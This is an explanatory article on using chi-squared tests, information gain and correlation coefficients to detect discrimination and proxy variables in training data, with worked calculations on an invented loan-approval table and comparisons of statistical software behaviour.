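# Using chi-squared tests, information gain and correlation to look for discrimination in training data

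## What the tests look for in training data

Chi-squared tests, information gain and correlation coefficients measure how far two variables are from being unrelated. People who build predictive models use them to choose a model's inputs. Auditors apply them to the data before anyone trains a model on it, to check whether the recorded outcomes differ between, say, women and men, and whether a person's gender can be inferred from other columns.

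### How a model repeats past decisions

A lender that wants to automate its decisions starts with a file of old applications. Each row describes one person, with columns for details such as income, occupation and years of credit history, and a last column for the lender's decision. A learning algorithm searches the file for a rule that predicts the decision from the other columns. This rule is the model, which the lender then applies to new applicants.

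The search favours whatever rule agrees best with the old decisions, whether those decisions were good or bad. Most methods assume that the historical data is correct and represents the population well, but *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) points out that this is often far from true. In *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of prejudiced staff who rejected women's loan applications more often than men's. A model trained on those decisions is likely to do the same.

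In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) imagine an employment bureau that trains a model to match candidates with jobs, counting a match as successful when the company hires the candidate. The companies have systematically favoured white men for senior board posts, so the model learns to favour them too. The bureau wants to predict who suits a job, but its records show whom companies hired, which reflects their prejudice. Making the model more accurate does not help, because accuracy is measured against those same records. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) make the general point that any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce an association between the recorded outcome and a protected characteristic.

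*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, describes a similar case at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. A member of staff studied how the admissions staff chose applicants and wrote a program to do the first screening. He adjusted it until, by 1979, its gradings had a 90–95% correlation with theirs. The application form did not ask about race, so the program used surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview regardless of their academic record, and as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have lost an interview purely because of sex or racial origin. The program's rules were written by hand, but a learning algorithm trained on the same past choices could have learned to use surnames without anyone writing a rule for it.

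### Attributes, labels, features and proxies

A protected attribute (A) is a personal characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that the law restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. The outcome label (Y) is the recorded result that a model learns to predict, such as "loan approved". Žliobaitė notes that discrimination can arise only where one value of the label is better for the person than another, such as a loan rather than a refusal, or an interest rate of 3% rather than 5%. A feature (X) is an input other than the protected attribute that the model may use, such as income.

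A proxy is a feature, or a set of features, that someone could use to infer whether a person belongs to a protected group. A postcode is a proxy for ethnicity in a city whose neighbourhoods divide along ethnic lines. Working hours can be a proxy for sex. The ICO describes a model that uses hours to recommend people for redundancy in a sector where more women than men work part-time.

Direct discrimination means treating people worse because of a protected attribute, as when a landlord turns a tenant away because of the tenant's race. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a group without justification. For example, a club that accepts only a driving licence as proof of identity excludes people whose poor eyesight prevents them from holding one. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers racial and ethnic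 origin, a neutral rule that disadvantages a group is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The closest US terms are disparate treatment for direct discrimination and disparate impact for indirect discrimination.

Deleting the protected attribute from the file often fails to remove discrimination, because its proxies remain. Banks used to refuse loans to residents of certain neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. Race was not formally a criterion, but the excluded neighbourhoods had far more non-white residents than average. Kamiran and Calders use the term "redlining effect" for discrimination that persists in a trained model after the protected attribute has been removed from the data. Lawyers have not yet settled whether using a proxy is direct or indirect discrimination. Weerts and colleagues argue that in EU law a criterion inextricably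 linked to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex, can make a decision directly discriminatory.

### Scoring inputs before training

The measures come from feature selection, a routine step in building models. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes datasets on gene activity with 6,000 to 60,000 variables and often fewer than 100 patients. Model builders first have to reduce the number of variables. One method that takes little computation, called filter feature selection, scores each variable separately by how strongly it is associated with the label and keeps those with the highest scores. The scoring happens before anyone fits a model and does not depend on which kind of model comes later.

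The main alternative to a filter is a wrapper, which trains and tests a model on many different subsets of the features. A wrapper chooses features by how well the model actually performs, but it takes far more computing time than a filter, which needs only one score per feature. With more than 20 features, there are over a million possible subsets to try.

Cunningham, Kathirgamanathan and Delany (2021), in *Feature Selection Tutorial with Python Examples*, explain the scoring with two small tables of sex against handedness. In one, left-handers make up the same proportion of men as of women, so knowing a person's sex doesn't help predict which hand they write with. In the other table the proportions differ, which makes sex a useful predictor. The chi-squared statistic and information gain both score the size of that difference, using different formulas. Their scores tend to agree. On a set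 of 2,310 image samples with 19 features, Cunningham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between them.

If the handedness table recorded loan approval instead of left-handedness, a high score for sex would mean that the lender's past decisions differed between men and women. A model builder may see that score as a reason to keep the sex column, but an auditor would see it as a warning of possible discrimination.

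Ghojogh, Samad and colleagues (2019) caution in *Feature Selection and Feature Extraction in Pattern Analysis* that a variable that looks uninformative alone can still be useful in combination with another. An audit that scores columns one at a time can therefore miss two harmless-looking features that together reveal a protected group, even though neither reveals it separately.

### Three pairs of variables

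Feature selection uses these tests to score each feature X against the label Y. The formulas work for any two columns, so an auditor who also has the protected attribute A can score A against Y and A against X.

| Pair | Question | What a strong association means |
|---|---|---|
| A with Y | Do recorded outcomes differ by group? | The data contains a gap that a model can learn |
| X with A | Is the feature a proxy? | The feature gives away something about group membership |
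| X with Y | Would the feature help a model to predict the label? | Training will probably give the feature some weight |

A strong association between A and Y may arise because the lender's staff were prejudiced, because one group had lower incomes, or because someone recorded outcomes less accurately for one group. Any of these can produce the same score, so a high score is a reason to investigate, but it can't show whether anyone discriminated. A weak association suggests that the groups have similar overall rates, but discrimination may still exist within parts of the data. For example, if one branch of a bank favoured men and another favoured women, the two effects could cancel out in the combined file.

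The association between X and A measures what Weerts and colleagues call proxy capacity, the extent to which the protected attribute can be recreated from the feature. Proxy capacity leads to harm only if there is also proxy use, meaning that the feature actually influences the predictions. In their example, an algorithm could probably predict skin colour from a set of face photographs, but this does not mean that every system trained on the photographs uses skin colour to anyone's disadvantage.

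Nobody can observe proxy use until a model exists. Before then, the association between a feature X and the label Y is the best available forecast of it, since training tends to give weight to features that predict the label. Suppose a lender's file includes postcodes, and postcode is strongly associated with ethnicity. If postcode has almost no association with past approvals, a model gains little by using it, at least on its own. A feature that predicts approval well but is unrelated to ethnicity is an ordinary useful input.

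The main concern is a feature associated with both the protected attribute A and the outcome Y. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) includes the same two conditions in its definition of a proxy in a trained model. The relevant part of the model must correlate closely with the protected attribute and have a causal influence on the model's behaviour. When A and Y are also associated, a model can use such a feature to reproduce the gap between the groups without seeing A. However, the three scores do not determine one another. A feature can be associated with both A and Y even when A and Y show no association with each other, because some other factor offsets it. An auditor who finds no gap in outcomes therefore still has reason to score the features.

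Researchers disagree about whether the definition of a proxy should involve the label. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve counts a feature as a proxy only if it predicts the outcome purely through its association with a demographic group. Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, objects that this definition depends on one prediction task and ignores the feature's overall relationship with the group, and proposes testing X against A alone. That test flags many features. Credit scores, for example, differ clearly between demographic groups, yet Sharma notes that practitioners have agreed to accept them. The Federal Reserve's definition is narrower, but applying it requires knowing why a feature predicts the label, which an association score can't show. For a first screening, it makes sense to calculate each feature's association with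 A and with the label, and keep the two scores separate. The auditor can then see which features reveal the group and which of those a model is likely to use, and consider only that short list when deciding what counts as a proxy.

### Where the idea came from

Data mining researchers took up the problem in the late 2000s. In *Discrimination aware data mining* (2008), Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini showed that removing the discriminatory attributes from a dataset is not enough to prevent discrimination when other background knowledge is available, such as who lives in which neighbourhood. In *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (2009), they used tables of counts to measure discrimination in historical decisions and added tests of statistical significance.

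Kamiran and Calders named the chi-squared test as one way to check whether sex and outcome are independent. They used the difference between two groups' success rates instead, but mentioned measures based on mutual information (another name for information gain) as a reasonable alternative. Their baseline method also uses correlation, deleting the protected attribute and the features that correlate most with it.

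Žliobaitė's survey suggests that established feature-selection measures could, in principle, also measure discrimination. The stronger the relation between the protected attribute and the label, the larger the discrimination would be. Žliobaitė acknowledges that this treats every difference between groups as discriminatory. The survey presents such measures mainly as components of other measures that allow for legitimate explanations, such as a difference in education.

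*Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) measures the association between the protected attribute and the label in training data using the phi coefficient, a form of correlation for two yes-or-no variables. It then changes the recorded attribute to adjust that association. Sharma cites earlier research by Black and colleagues in which lending practitioners described looking for variables "highly correlated with a prohibited basis" and sorting them into green, yellow and red lists.

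### The data an audit needs

To run the tests, an auditor needs a file with one row per person that holds the label, the features and the protected attribute. The protected attribute is usually the hardest to get, because organisations often leave it out of their records on purpose, believing that a decision-maker who does not know a person's sex or ethnic origin cannot discriminate. Without it, the auditor cannot compare outcomes between groups or tell which features are proxies for it.

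An auditor can have the protected attribute in the audit file without giving it to the model. Žliobaitė accepts using the attribute to build a model, as long as the finished model does not need it to make a decision. A model built without that information might turn out fair, but only by chance. The ICO describes an organisation that collects the religious beliefs of a sample of job applicants solely to test whether its CV-scoring system disadvantages some of them. In the St George's case, the Commission for Racial Equality recommended adding a question on racial origin to the national application form, since nobody could judge a school's share of minority students without knowing their share among applicants. Lowry and Macpherson thought it ironic that protecting minorities should require identifying them on a form.

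Lenders that lack the attribute usually estimate it, often from surname and address, and errors in those estimates carry over into the results. Privacy law also limits what organisations may collect. In the EU, amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the legal basis for processing sensitive data where it is strictly necessary to detect bias, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from the privacy association IAPP.

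A small invented lending file of 1,000 loan applicants shows how the tests work. The protected attribute has two values, group A and group B (A alone still stands for the attribute), and the label is the lender's decision. The lender approved 140 of the 400 applicants in group A and 300 of the 600 in group B.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 140 | 260 | 400 |
| Group B | 300 | 300 | 600 |
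| Total | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |

A test of A with Y needs only these counts. To test a feature as a proxy for A, the auditor makes the same kind of table but puts the feature's values across the top instead of the decisions.

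## How chi-squared, information gain and correlation are calculated

In the loan table, the lender approved 35% of applicants in group A and 50% in group B. Chi-squared, information gain and correlation each express that difference as a single number, calculated from the table's four counts.

### The chi-squared statistic

The chi-squared statistic compares the actual counts with the counts expected if group and decision were independent, meaning that both groups had the same approval rate. The lender approved 440 of the 1,000 applicants, or 44%. At that rate, group A's 400 applicants would have received 176 approvals and 224 refusals, and group B's 600 applicants 264 approvals and 336 refusals. The expected count for any cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the total number of applicants.

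The auditor then takes each cell's observed count O and expected count E, squares the difference, divides by E, and adds up the results:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Squaring stops positive and negative differences from cancelling out. Dividing by the expected count, E, makes a difference of 36 count for more in a cell where E is 176 than in one where E is 336.

| Cell | Observed | Expected | Difference | (O − E)² / E |
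|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 140 | 176 | −36 | 7.36 |
| Group A, refused | 260 | 224 | +36 | 5.79 |
| Group B, approved | 300 | 264 | +36 | 4.91 |
| Group B, refused | 300 | 336 | −36 | 3.86 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 21.92 |

All four differences have the same size because the row and column totals are fixed. Given those totals and the 140 approvals in group A, the other three counts can be found by subtraction. Only one count can vary, so the table has one degree of freedom. A table with r rows and c columns has (r − 1) × (c − 1) degrees of freedom.

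Karl Pearson, who introduced the chi-squared test in 1900, set the degrees of freedom at one less than the number of cells, which gives three for a two-by-two table. Marinescu and Balcau (2025) recount in *On the use of Mutual Information for Testing Independence* that Ronald Fisher corrected this two decades later, after years of controversy. The error mattered most in small tables, where it made real associations look like chance. In a two-by-two table, it raised the usual significance threshold from 3.84 to 7.81.

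To interpret a total of 21.9, an auditor needs to know how large the statistic tends to get by chance. If the 440 approvals and 560 refusals were assigned at random to the 1,000 applicants, the two approval rates would rarely match exactly, so the statistic would rarely be zero, but it would usually be small. The p-value is the share of such random assignments that would give a statistic at least as large as the observed one. Software can calculate it without simulating the assignments, because a standard curve, the chi-squared distribution, closely approximates the results when the counts are large enough. With one degree of freedom, the statistic exceeds 3.84 in 5% of random assignments, 6.63 in 1% and 10.83 in 0.1%. For 21.9, the p-value is about 0.000003, or three in a million.

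*Secure Two-Party Feature Selection* (Rao, Long and colleagues, 2019) lists the same thresholds as confidence levels, so a value above 10.83 rejects independence with more than 99.9% confidence. The p-value is the probability of seeing data at least this extreme if the variables are independent, so the 99.9% is not the probability that the association is real. The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the gap, because the statistic grows with the number of applicants as well as with the gap.

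The curve becomes unreliable when counts are small. An often-quoted guideline, mentioned in the documentation for the scientific Python library SciPy, is that every observed and expected count should be at least 5. Ghojogh and colleagues write that the expected counts themselves become inaccurate for feature values that occur rarely. No count in the loan table is below 140, so small counts are not a problem there.

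### Information gain

Information gain is based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. For a decision with two possible results, whose proportions are p and q, the formula is:

H = −p log₂ p − q log₂ q

The lender approved 44% of applicants and refused 56%, so the entropy of the decision is 0.5211 + 0.4684, or about 0.990 bits, close to that of a coin toss. The entropy is 0.934 bits within group A, where the split is 35% to 65%, and exactly 1 bit within group B, where the split is even.

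Weighting each group's entropy by its share of applicants gives an average of 0.4 × 0.934 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.974 bits, which is the average uncertainty that remains once the group is known. The information gain is the original entropy minus this average, 0.990 − 0.974, or about 0.016 bits. Learning that an applicant belongs to group B slightly raises the uncertainty about the decision, from 0.990 bits to 1. But the average over all applicants can never exceed the original entropy, so the gain is never negative.

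A gain of 0.016 bits removes only 1.6% of the original uncertainty, which looks negligible beside a gap of 15 percentage points. The gain is small because it measures how well the group predicts individual decisions, and here the group predicts them badly. Someone who guessed "refused" for every applicant would be right 560 times out of 1,000. Knowing each applicant's group would not improve that score, because most applicants in group A were refused and those in group B were refused about half the time. An auditor used to feature selection, where a useful input may score far higher, could easily dismiss a gap that matters a great deal to the people in group A.

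Knowing the decision reduces uncertainty about the group by the same 0.016 bits, which is why the measure is also called mutual information.

### Correlation

The Pearson correlation coefficient measures how closely two columns of numbers follow a straight line. It is the covariance of the two columns divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1. To use it on the loan file, the auditor codes group B as 1 and group A as 0, and approved as 1 and refused as 0.

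For columns of zeros and ones, the covariance is the share of people who have a 1 in both, minus the share expected under independence. Approved applicants in group B make up 0.300 of the file, and independence would give 0.6 × 0.44 = 0.264, so the covariance is 0.036. This is the difference of 36 from the chi-squared calculation, divided by 1,000. The standard deviations are 0.490 for the group column and 0.496 for the decision column. Dividing 0.036 by their product gives a correlation of 0.148, which is also called the phi coefficient.

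Phi is close to the gap in approval rates, 0.15, only because both columns split fairly evenly. In general, phi is the gap multiplied by the standard deviation of the group column and divided by that of the decision column. If only 40 of the 1,000 applicants belonged to group A, with approval rates still at 35% and 50%, phi would drop to 0.059, although each member of group A would have the same chance of approval as before. A low phi can therefore mean that the disadvantaged group is small.

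### Why the three results agree

On a two-by-two table, chi-squared and phi are the same measurement on different scales. Rao and colleagues use a shortcut for chi-squared that makes this visible. If a and b are the approvals and refusals in the first group, and c and d those in the second, then:

χ² = N (ad − bc)² / (product of the two row totals and two column totals)

For the loan table, this is 1,000 × (140 × 300 − 260 × 300)² / (400 × 600 × 440 × 560), which again comes to 21.9. The same formula without the N gives phi², so χ² = N × phi². Here that is 1,000 × 0.148², or 21.9.

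Many auditors would instead compare the two approval rates with a two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap between them by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that arises by chance. The standard error here is √(0.44 × 0.56 × (1/400 + 1/600)), or 0.03204, so the z-score is 0.15 / 0.03204 = 4.68. Its square, 21.9, equals the chi-squared statistic, and the two tests give the same p-value.

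Chi-squared can be approximated from information gain. The conversion is simplest when the gain is measured in nats, which use natural logarithms instead of logarithms to base 2. One bit is about 0.693 nats, so the gain of 0.0160 bits is 0.0111 nats. Multiplying the gain in nats by 2N gives the G statistic, a later alternative to chi-squared that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson presented in 1933. On the loan table, G is 22.1 and chi-squared is 21.9. *Markov chain order estimation with parametric significance tests of conditional mutual information* (2015) gives the conversion from bits as chi-squared ≈ 2N × ln 2 × the gain.

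In *Mutual Information second order expansion is the Pearson's chi-square statistic*, Marinescu (2026) derives the connection by writing information gain as a series of ever smaller terms around the point of independence. The first-order term is zero, and the second-order term multiplied by 2N is exactly the chi-squared statistic. The higher-order terms make up the difference between chi-squared and G. On the loan table, the third-order term adds 0.107 and the fourth-order term adds 0.099. Together, these account for nearly all of the difference.

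The approximation gets worse as the association gets stronger. If the lender had approved everyone in one group of 440 and nobody in another group of 560, chi-squared would be 1,000 and G would be 1,372. The difference hardly matters there, because both figures are far too large to put down to chance. Near the threshold for significance, where a difference could change the result of the test, the two are normally close in a file of this size.

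If an audit reports a significant chi-squared test, a positive information gain and a significant correlation for the same two columns, it has reported one finding three times. The results don't independently confirm each other, because if the lender's staff had recorded some decisions wrongly, all three numbers would be wrong.

The choice among them can therefore rest on convenience. Rao and colleagues wanted two parties, one holding a feature and the other holding the labels, to score the feature without showing each other their data. They chose chi-squared because it needs only addition and multiplication, which their encryption method could perform on encrypted values, whereas information gain needs logarithms. They designed the method for companies that trade data, but it could also suit an audit in which one body holds the ethnicity records and the lender holds the decisions.

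### More than two groups or outcomes

Phi has no direct equivalent for a column with three or more unordered categories, because the categories can't be sensibly numbered. Chi-squared and information gain use the same formulas as before. Suppose the lender's records divided group B into two halves of 300 applicants, with 180 approvals in one half and 120 in the other. The approval rates would then be 35% for group A and 60% and 40% for the two halves of group B. Chi-squared would rise from 21.9 to 46.3, with two degrees of freedom, and information gain would double to 0.033 bits. The original table combined the two halves, so it didn't show the difference between them.

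Cramér's V puts the chi-squared statistic on a scale from 0 to 1 for a table of any size:

V = √( χ² / (N × m) )

Here m is one less than the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. With three groups and two outcomes, m is 1 and V is 0.215. If the lender also recorded a third outcome, such as "referred to a manager", m would be 2. On a two-by-two table, V is phi without its sign.

Both V and information gain tend to be higher for columns with many categories, even when these have nothing to do with the outcome. If two columns are independent, the G statistic is on average about equal to its degrees of freedom. A column of 50 district codes assigned at random to the loan file would have 49 degrees of freedom, so its expected information gain would be 49 / 2,000 nats, or 0.035 bits. That is more than twice the gain from the protected attribute, and V would be about 0.22, compared with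 0.148 for the protected attribute, so an auditor who ranked columns by either score would put the random one first.

The chi-squared test's p-value accounts for the number of categories in a column. The 5% threshold is 66.3 with 49 degrees of freedom, compared with 3.84 with one. Alternatively, the auditor can subtract the information gain expected by chance from each column's gain before comparing columns.

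Ghojogh and colleagues describe another way to rescale information gain, called symmetrical uncertainty. It doubles the gain and divides it by the sum of the two columns' entropies, which gives a value between 0 and 1. For the loan table it is 2 × 0.016 / (0.971 + 0.990), or 0.016. Dividing by the entropies partly offsets the advantage of columns with many categories, since these usually have high entropy.

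### Numeric features

Many features in a lending file are numbers, such as income or years of credit history. Pearson's coefficient handles these directly. It also works when one column is numeric and the other has only two values. In that case, it reflects the difference between the two groups' averages. Extreme values can distort it, such as a single applicant's income of several million pounds. Spearman's coefficient avoids this by replacing each value with its rank before calculating the correlation, so that applicant counts only as the highest earner. It also detects relationships that rise steadily but not in a straight line.

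Both coefficients can miss a relation that changes direction. Suppose the loan file contains 300 applicants aged 25, 400 aged 45 and 300 aged 65, and the 440 approvals are spread as follows:

| Age | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| 45 | 400 | 260 | 65% |
| 65 | 300 | 90 | 30% |

The refusal rate is U-shaped, high for the youngest and oldest applicants and low in between. Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients are both exactly zero, because the rise in approvals from age 25 to 45 cancels the fall from 45 to 65. Information gain is 0.087 bits, more than five times the gain from the protected attribute in the original table. Chi-squared is 119, and V is 0.35. An auditor who used only a correlation coefficient to check age would conclude that it had no connection with the lender's decisions, even though applicants aged 45 were more than twice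 as likely to get a loan as the others.

An auditor who relies on correlation can miss proxies for group membership. If everyone in group B earned £30,000, and half of group A earned £20,000 and the other half £40,000, the two groups would have the same average income. The correlation between income and group would be zero, even though the auditor could tell every applicant's group from their income.

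Marinescu and Balcau point out that mutual information is zero if and only if two variables are independent, so it can in principle detect a relation of any shape. However, it is hard to estimate from a limited sample, especially for continuous variables, where nearly every value may occur only once. They also note that no test of independence is best in all cases and that very complex tests may be difficult to interpret.

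The usual solution, which Cunningham and colleagues also recommend for chi-squared, is to sort the numbers into bins, such as age bands, and treat the bins as categories. The choice of bins can change the result. With the ages above, comparing people under 45 with everyone else gives approval rates of 30% and 50%, so the young appear to be at a disadvantage. Comparing people over 45 with everyone else gives the same two rates, but this time the old appear to be at a disadvantage. It takes at least three bins to show that both groups are. It is therefore safer to choose the bins before looking at the outcomes, and to check whether a different choice changes the conclusion.

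### Which group is worse off

Chi-squared, information gain and Cramér's V show that approval rates differ but not which group has the lower one. If the lender had approved 212 applicants in group A and 228 in group B, group A would have the higher approval rate, 53% against 38%. Every observed count would still differ from its expected count by 36, so chi-squared would still be 21.9 and V 0.148, and information gain would still round to 0.016 bits.

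Phi and the other correlation coefficients have a sign, but its meaning depends on how the columns are coded. The loan table gives +0.148 if group B is coded as 1 and −0.148 if group A is coded as 1. The approval rates show the direction most reliably, so an auditor should always report them next to the score.

### Differences between software packages

Standard Python software may give different answers for the loan table. SciPy's chi-squared function gives 21.3 instead of 21.9 because, by default, it applies Yates's correction to tables with one degree of freedom. The correction moves each observed count half a unit towards its expected count, which makes the test slightly more conservative. The auditor can switch it off. The same function can also calculate the G statistic, but the correction applies there by default too, giving 21.5 instead of 22.1.

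Scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, produces a bigger discrepancy. Its chi-squared scorer gives 13.1 for the loan table if the auditor codes group A as 1 and group B as 0, and 8.8 if the codes are swapped. The code (Michel, Thirion and colleagues, *Source code for sklearn.feature_selection._univariate_selection*) adds up the feature's values separately for each label and compares these sums with the ones expected under independence. When group A is coded 1, the sums are its 140 approvals and 260 refusals. Group B adds nothing because it is coded 0, so the scorer leaves out that group's half of the chi-squared table. The two scores add up to the full 21.9. Because each score is too low, its p-value is too high, at about 0.0003 for 13.1 and 0.003 for 8.8, instead of 0.000003.

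The method was designed for word counts, where it makes sense. A reply to Xu, in *perform chi 2 feature selection on tf and tf idf vectors*, explains that adding up a word's counts across all documents of one class gives the number of times the word occurs in that class. The method makes much less sense for category codes. Suppose a lender has three branches, coded 0, 1 and 2. Branch 1 approves everyone, while branches 0 and 2 have the same number of applicants and refuse them all. The branch completely determines the decision, so V is 1. But the average code is 1 among both approved and refused applicants, so scikit-learn's score is zero.

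Lightrun's *chi2 should support categorical data other than binary or document count* describes a similar case, copied from a bug report by a user with 300 records and six categorical features. The scorer gave one feature 1.4, the lowest score of the six, while SciPy gave it 127.5, the highest. Someone using the scorer to look for proxies could have ruled out the feature that most needed checking. Another user asked for a note in the documentation that the function is not equivalent to Pearson's test for categorical variables.

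The documentation for scikit-learn's *sklearn.feature_selection.chi2* specifies that features must be non-negative integers, such as yes-or-no values or counts, and that users need to bin continuous features first. Even then, each bin needs its own column of zeros and ones, because the function would otherwise add up the bin numbers. The simplest remedy is to build a table of counts and pass it to SciPy. An auditor who prefers scikit-learn can make one column for every category, including both groups in a two-group file, and add up the columns' scores to get the full chi-squared statistic.

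scikit-learn's *sklearn.feature_selection.mutual_info_classif* calculates information gain in nats, so the correct figure for the loan table is 0.011, not 0.016. By default, it treats the columns of an ordinary data table as continuous, adds a little random noise to the values and estimates the gain from the distances between neighbouring points. The documentation warns that treating discrete data as continuous, or the reverse, usually gives incorrect results, so the auditor has to mark a column such as group membership as discrete.

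### Choosing a measure

The type of data largely determines which measure to use.

| Data | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Two columns with two values each | Phi, with a chi-squared test for the p-value | The sign depends on the coding |
| Unordered categories, with three or more in at least one column | Cramér's V or information gain, with a chi-squared test | Columns with many categories score higher by chance |
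| Numbers or ranks that rise or fall together | Spearman's coefficient | It can miss U-shaped relations |
| Numbers that follow a straight line | Pearson's coefficient | Extreme values can distort it, and it can miss curves |
| Numbers with a relation of unknown shape | Information gain, or Cramér's V after binning | The result depends on the bins or the estimation method |

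## Judging whether a gap in recorded outcomes is real and large enough to matter

In the loan table, the two groups' approval rates differ by 15 percentage points. An auditor has to judge whether chance could have produced such a gap and whether it is large enough to matter to the applicants. The p-value helps only with the first question. To judge the gap's size, the auditor needs to compare the rates themselves, often using the impact ratio.

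### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by that of the most favoured group. For group A it is 35% / 50%, or 0.70. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) generally regards a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as evidence that a hiring procedure has an adverse impact. This threshold is a rule of thumb for enforcement, not a definition of discrimination, and according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* the agency is close to dropping its decades-old hiring guidelines. The same calculation works for loans. Group A's ratio is well below 0.80, although the information gain for the same table is only 0.016 bits.

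The impact ratio depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.92, which is close to parity, yet the lender refuses the second group five times as often. With approval rates of 2% and 1%, the ratio is 0.50, but the gap is only one percentage point. Looking at the gap and the ratio together is safer.

The ratio also ignores sample size. Raghavan and Kim illustrate this in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* with two firms that each hired 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, a ratio of 0.67. One firm had 100 applicants of each sex, and the other had ten of each and hired three men and two women. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed the rule for disadvantaging men instead. Even the larger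 firm's gap is weak evidence, with a chi-squared of 2.67 and a p-value of 0.10.

*An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, written soon after the guidelines came out, showed that the rule can produce large errors in both directions. For example, if a file had 40 applicants in group A and 60 in group B, and both groups had the same underlying approval rate of 44%, chance would push the ratio of approval rates below 0.80 about a third of the time. If the underlying rates were 35% and 50%, the file would still pass about three times in ten. The EEOC's wording allows for this, since a large difference may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a small one may count if it is both statistically and practically significant.

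### The same gap in files of different sizes

Chi-squared grows in proportion to the number of applicants when the rates stay the same. The first three rows below keep the loan table's rates and its 40:60 split between the groups. The last row has 50,000 people in each group and almost equal rates.

| Applicants | Approval rates | Chi-squared | p-value | Gap in points, with 95% interval | Impact ratio |
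|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35% and 50% | 2.2 | 0.14 | 15 (−4.5 to 34.5) | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 35% and 50% | 21.9 | 0.000003 | 15 (8.8 to 21.2) | 0.70 |
| 100,000 | 35% and 50% | 2,190 | practically 0 | 15 (14.4 to 15.6) | 0.70 |
| 100,000 | 49% and 50% | 10.0 | 0.002 | 1 (0.4 to 1.6) | 0.98 |

The one-point gap in the last row is statistically significant but the 15-point gap in the first row is not, so an auditor who ranked these files by p-value would put a trivial difference ahead of a potentially serious one. DataEval's *Parity*, the documentation for a tool that checks before training whether labels are independent of other recorded factors, recommends action whenever they are not. In a file of 100,000 people, that advice would apply to nearly every factor.

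The p-value is how often a lender whose decisions had nothing to do with group membership would end up with a gap at least as large as the one recorded. It is meaningful even though a lender's file usually contains every past applicant rather than a random sample, because it concerns the process behind the decisions. Even a gap that arose by chance is in the file, and a model could learn it. A gap that is not due to chance may still have an explanation other than discrimination, so Žliobaitė goes too far in writing that discrimination is present if a test rejects the hypothesis of no difference.

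The p-values and intervals also assume that each row is a separate person. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares two groups in a hospital dataset that had 43 and 31 readmissions, from only 38 and 24 patients. If a lender's file has a separate row for each repeat application, the results will look more certain than they are.

### Why a non-significant result does not show equality

With 100 applicants, the p-value of 0.14 means that the auditor can't rule out chance. The auditor can't rule out a very large gap either. The 95% interval is the range of underlying gaps that are reasonably compatible with the data. To calculate it, the auditor takes the standard error of the gap, using each group's own rate:

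SE = √(0.35 × 0.65 / 40 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 60) = 0.099

The interval is the observed gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 15 ± 19.5 points. It runs from group A being 4.5 points better off to 34.5 points worse off. Reporting this as "no evidence of a gap" would be misleading. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the more general point that a significance test can reject equality but can never confirm it with statistical significance.

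A test's power is the probability that it will detect a real gap. If the underlying rates are 35% and 50%, a test on 100 applicants will find a significant difference only about 31% of the time. To reach 80% power, the usual target, the auditor needs about 350 applicants. If the rates are 45% and 50%, the number rises to about 3,300, because detecting a gap one-third the size takes roughly nine times as many people.

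The size of the smaller group matters more than the total. If only 40 of the 1,000 applicants in the loan file belonged to group A, and the rates were still 35% and 50%, chi-squared would be 3.5 and the p-value 0.06. The other 960 people would add little information about how the lender treats group A. In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers found a similar problem when simulating tests for differences in trained models' accuracy between groups of students. With 1,000 test records, power reached 80% only for fairly large differences, and it dropped substantially when one group was much smaller than the other.

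To show that a gap is small, an auditor can use an equivalence test. The auditor assumes that the gap is at least as large as some tolerable margin, then checks whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, propose this method for audits of insurance prices. At the 5% level, a company passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise, the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass.

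If the auditor of the loan files sets the margin at 5 points in either direction, the file of 100 applicants gives insufficient information, because its 90% interval runs from −1 to 31 points. The file of 1,000 fails, with an interval of 10 to 20 points. The file of 100,000, with rates of 49% and 50%, passes, with an interval of 0.5 to 1.5 points. Its gap is statistically significant but smaller than the margin.

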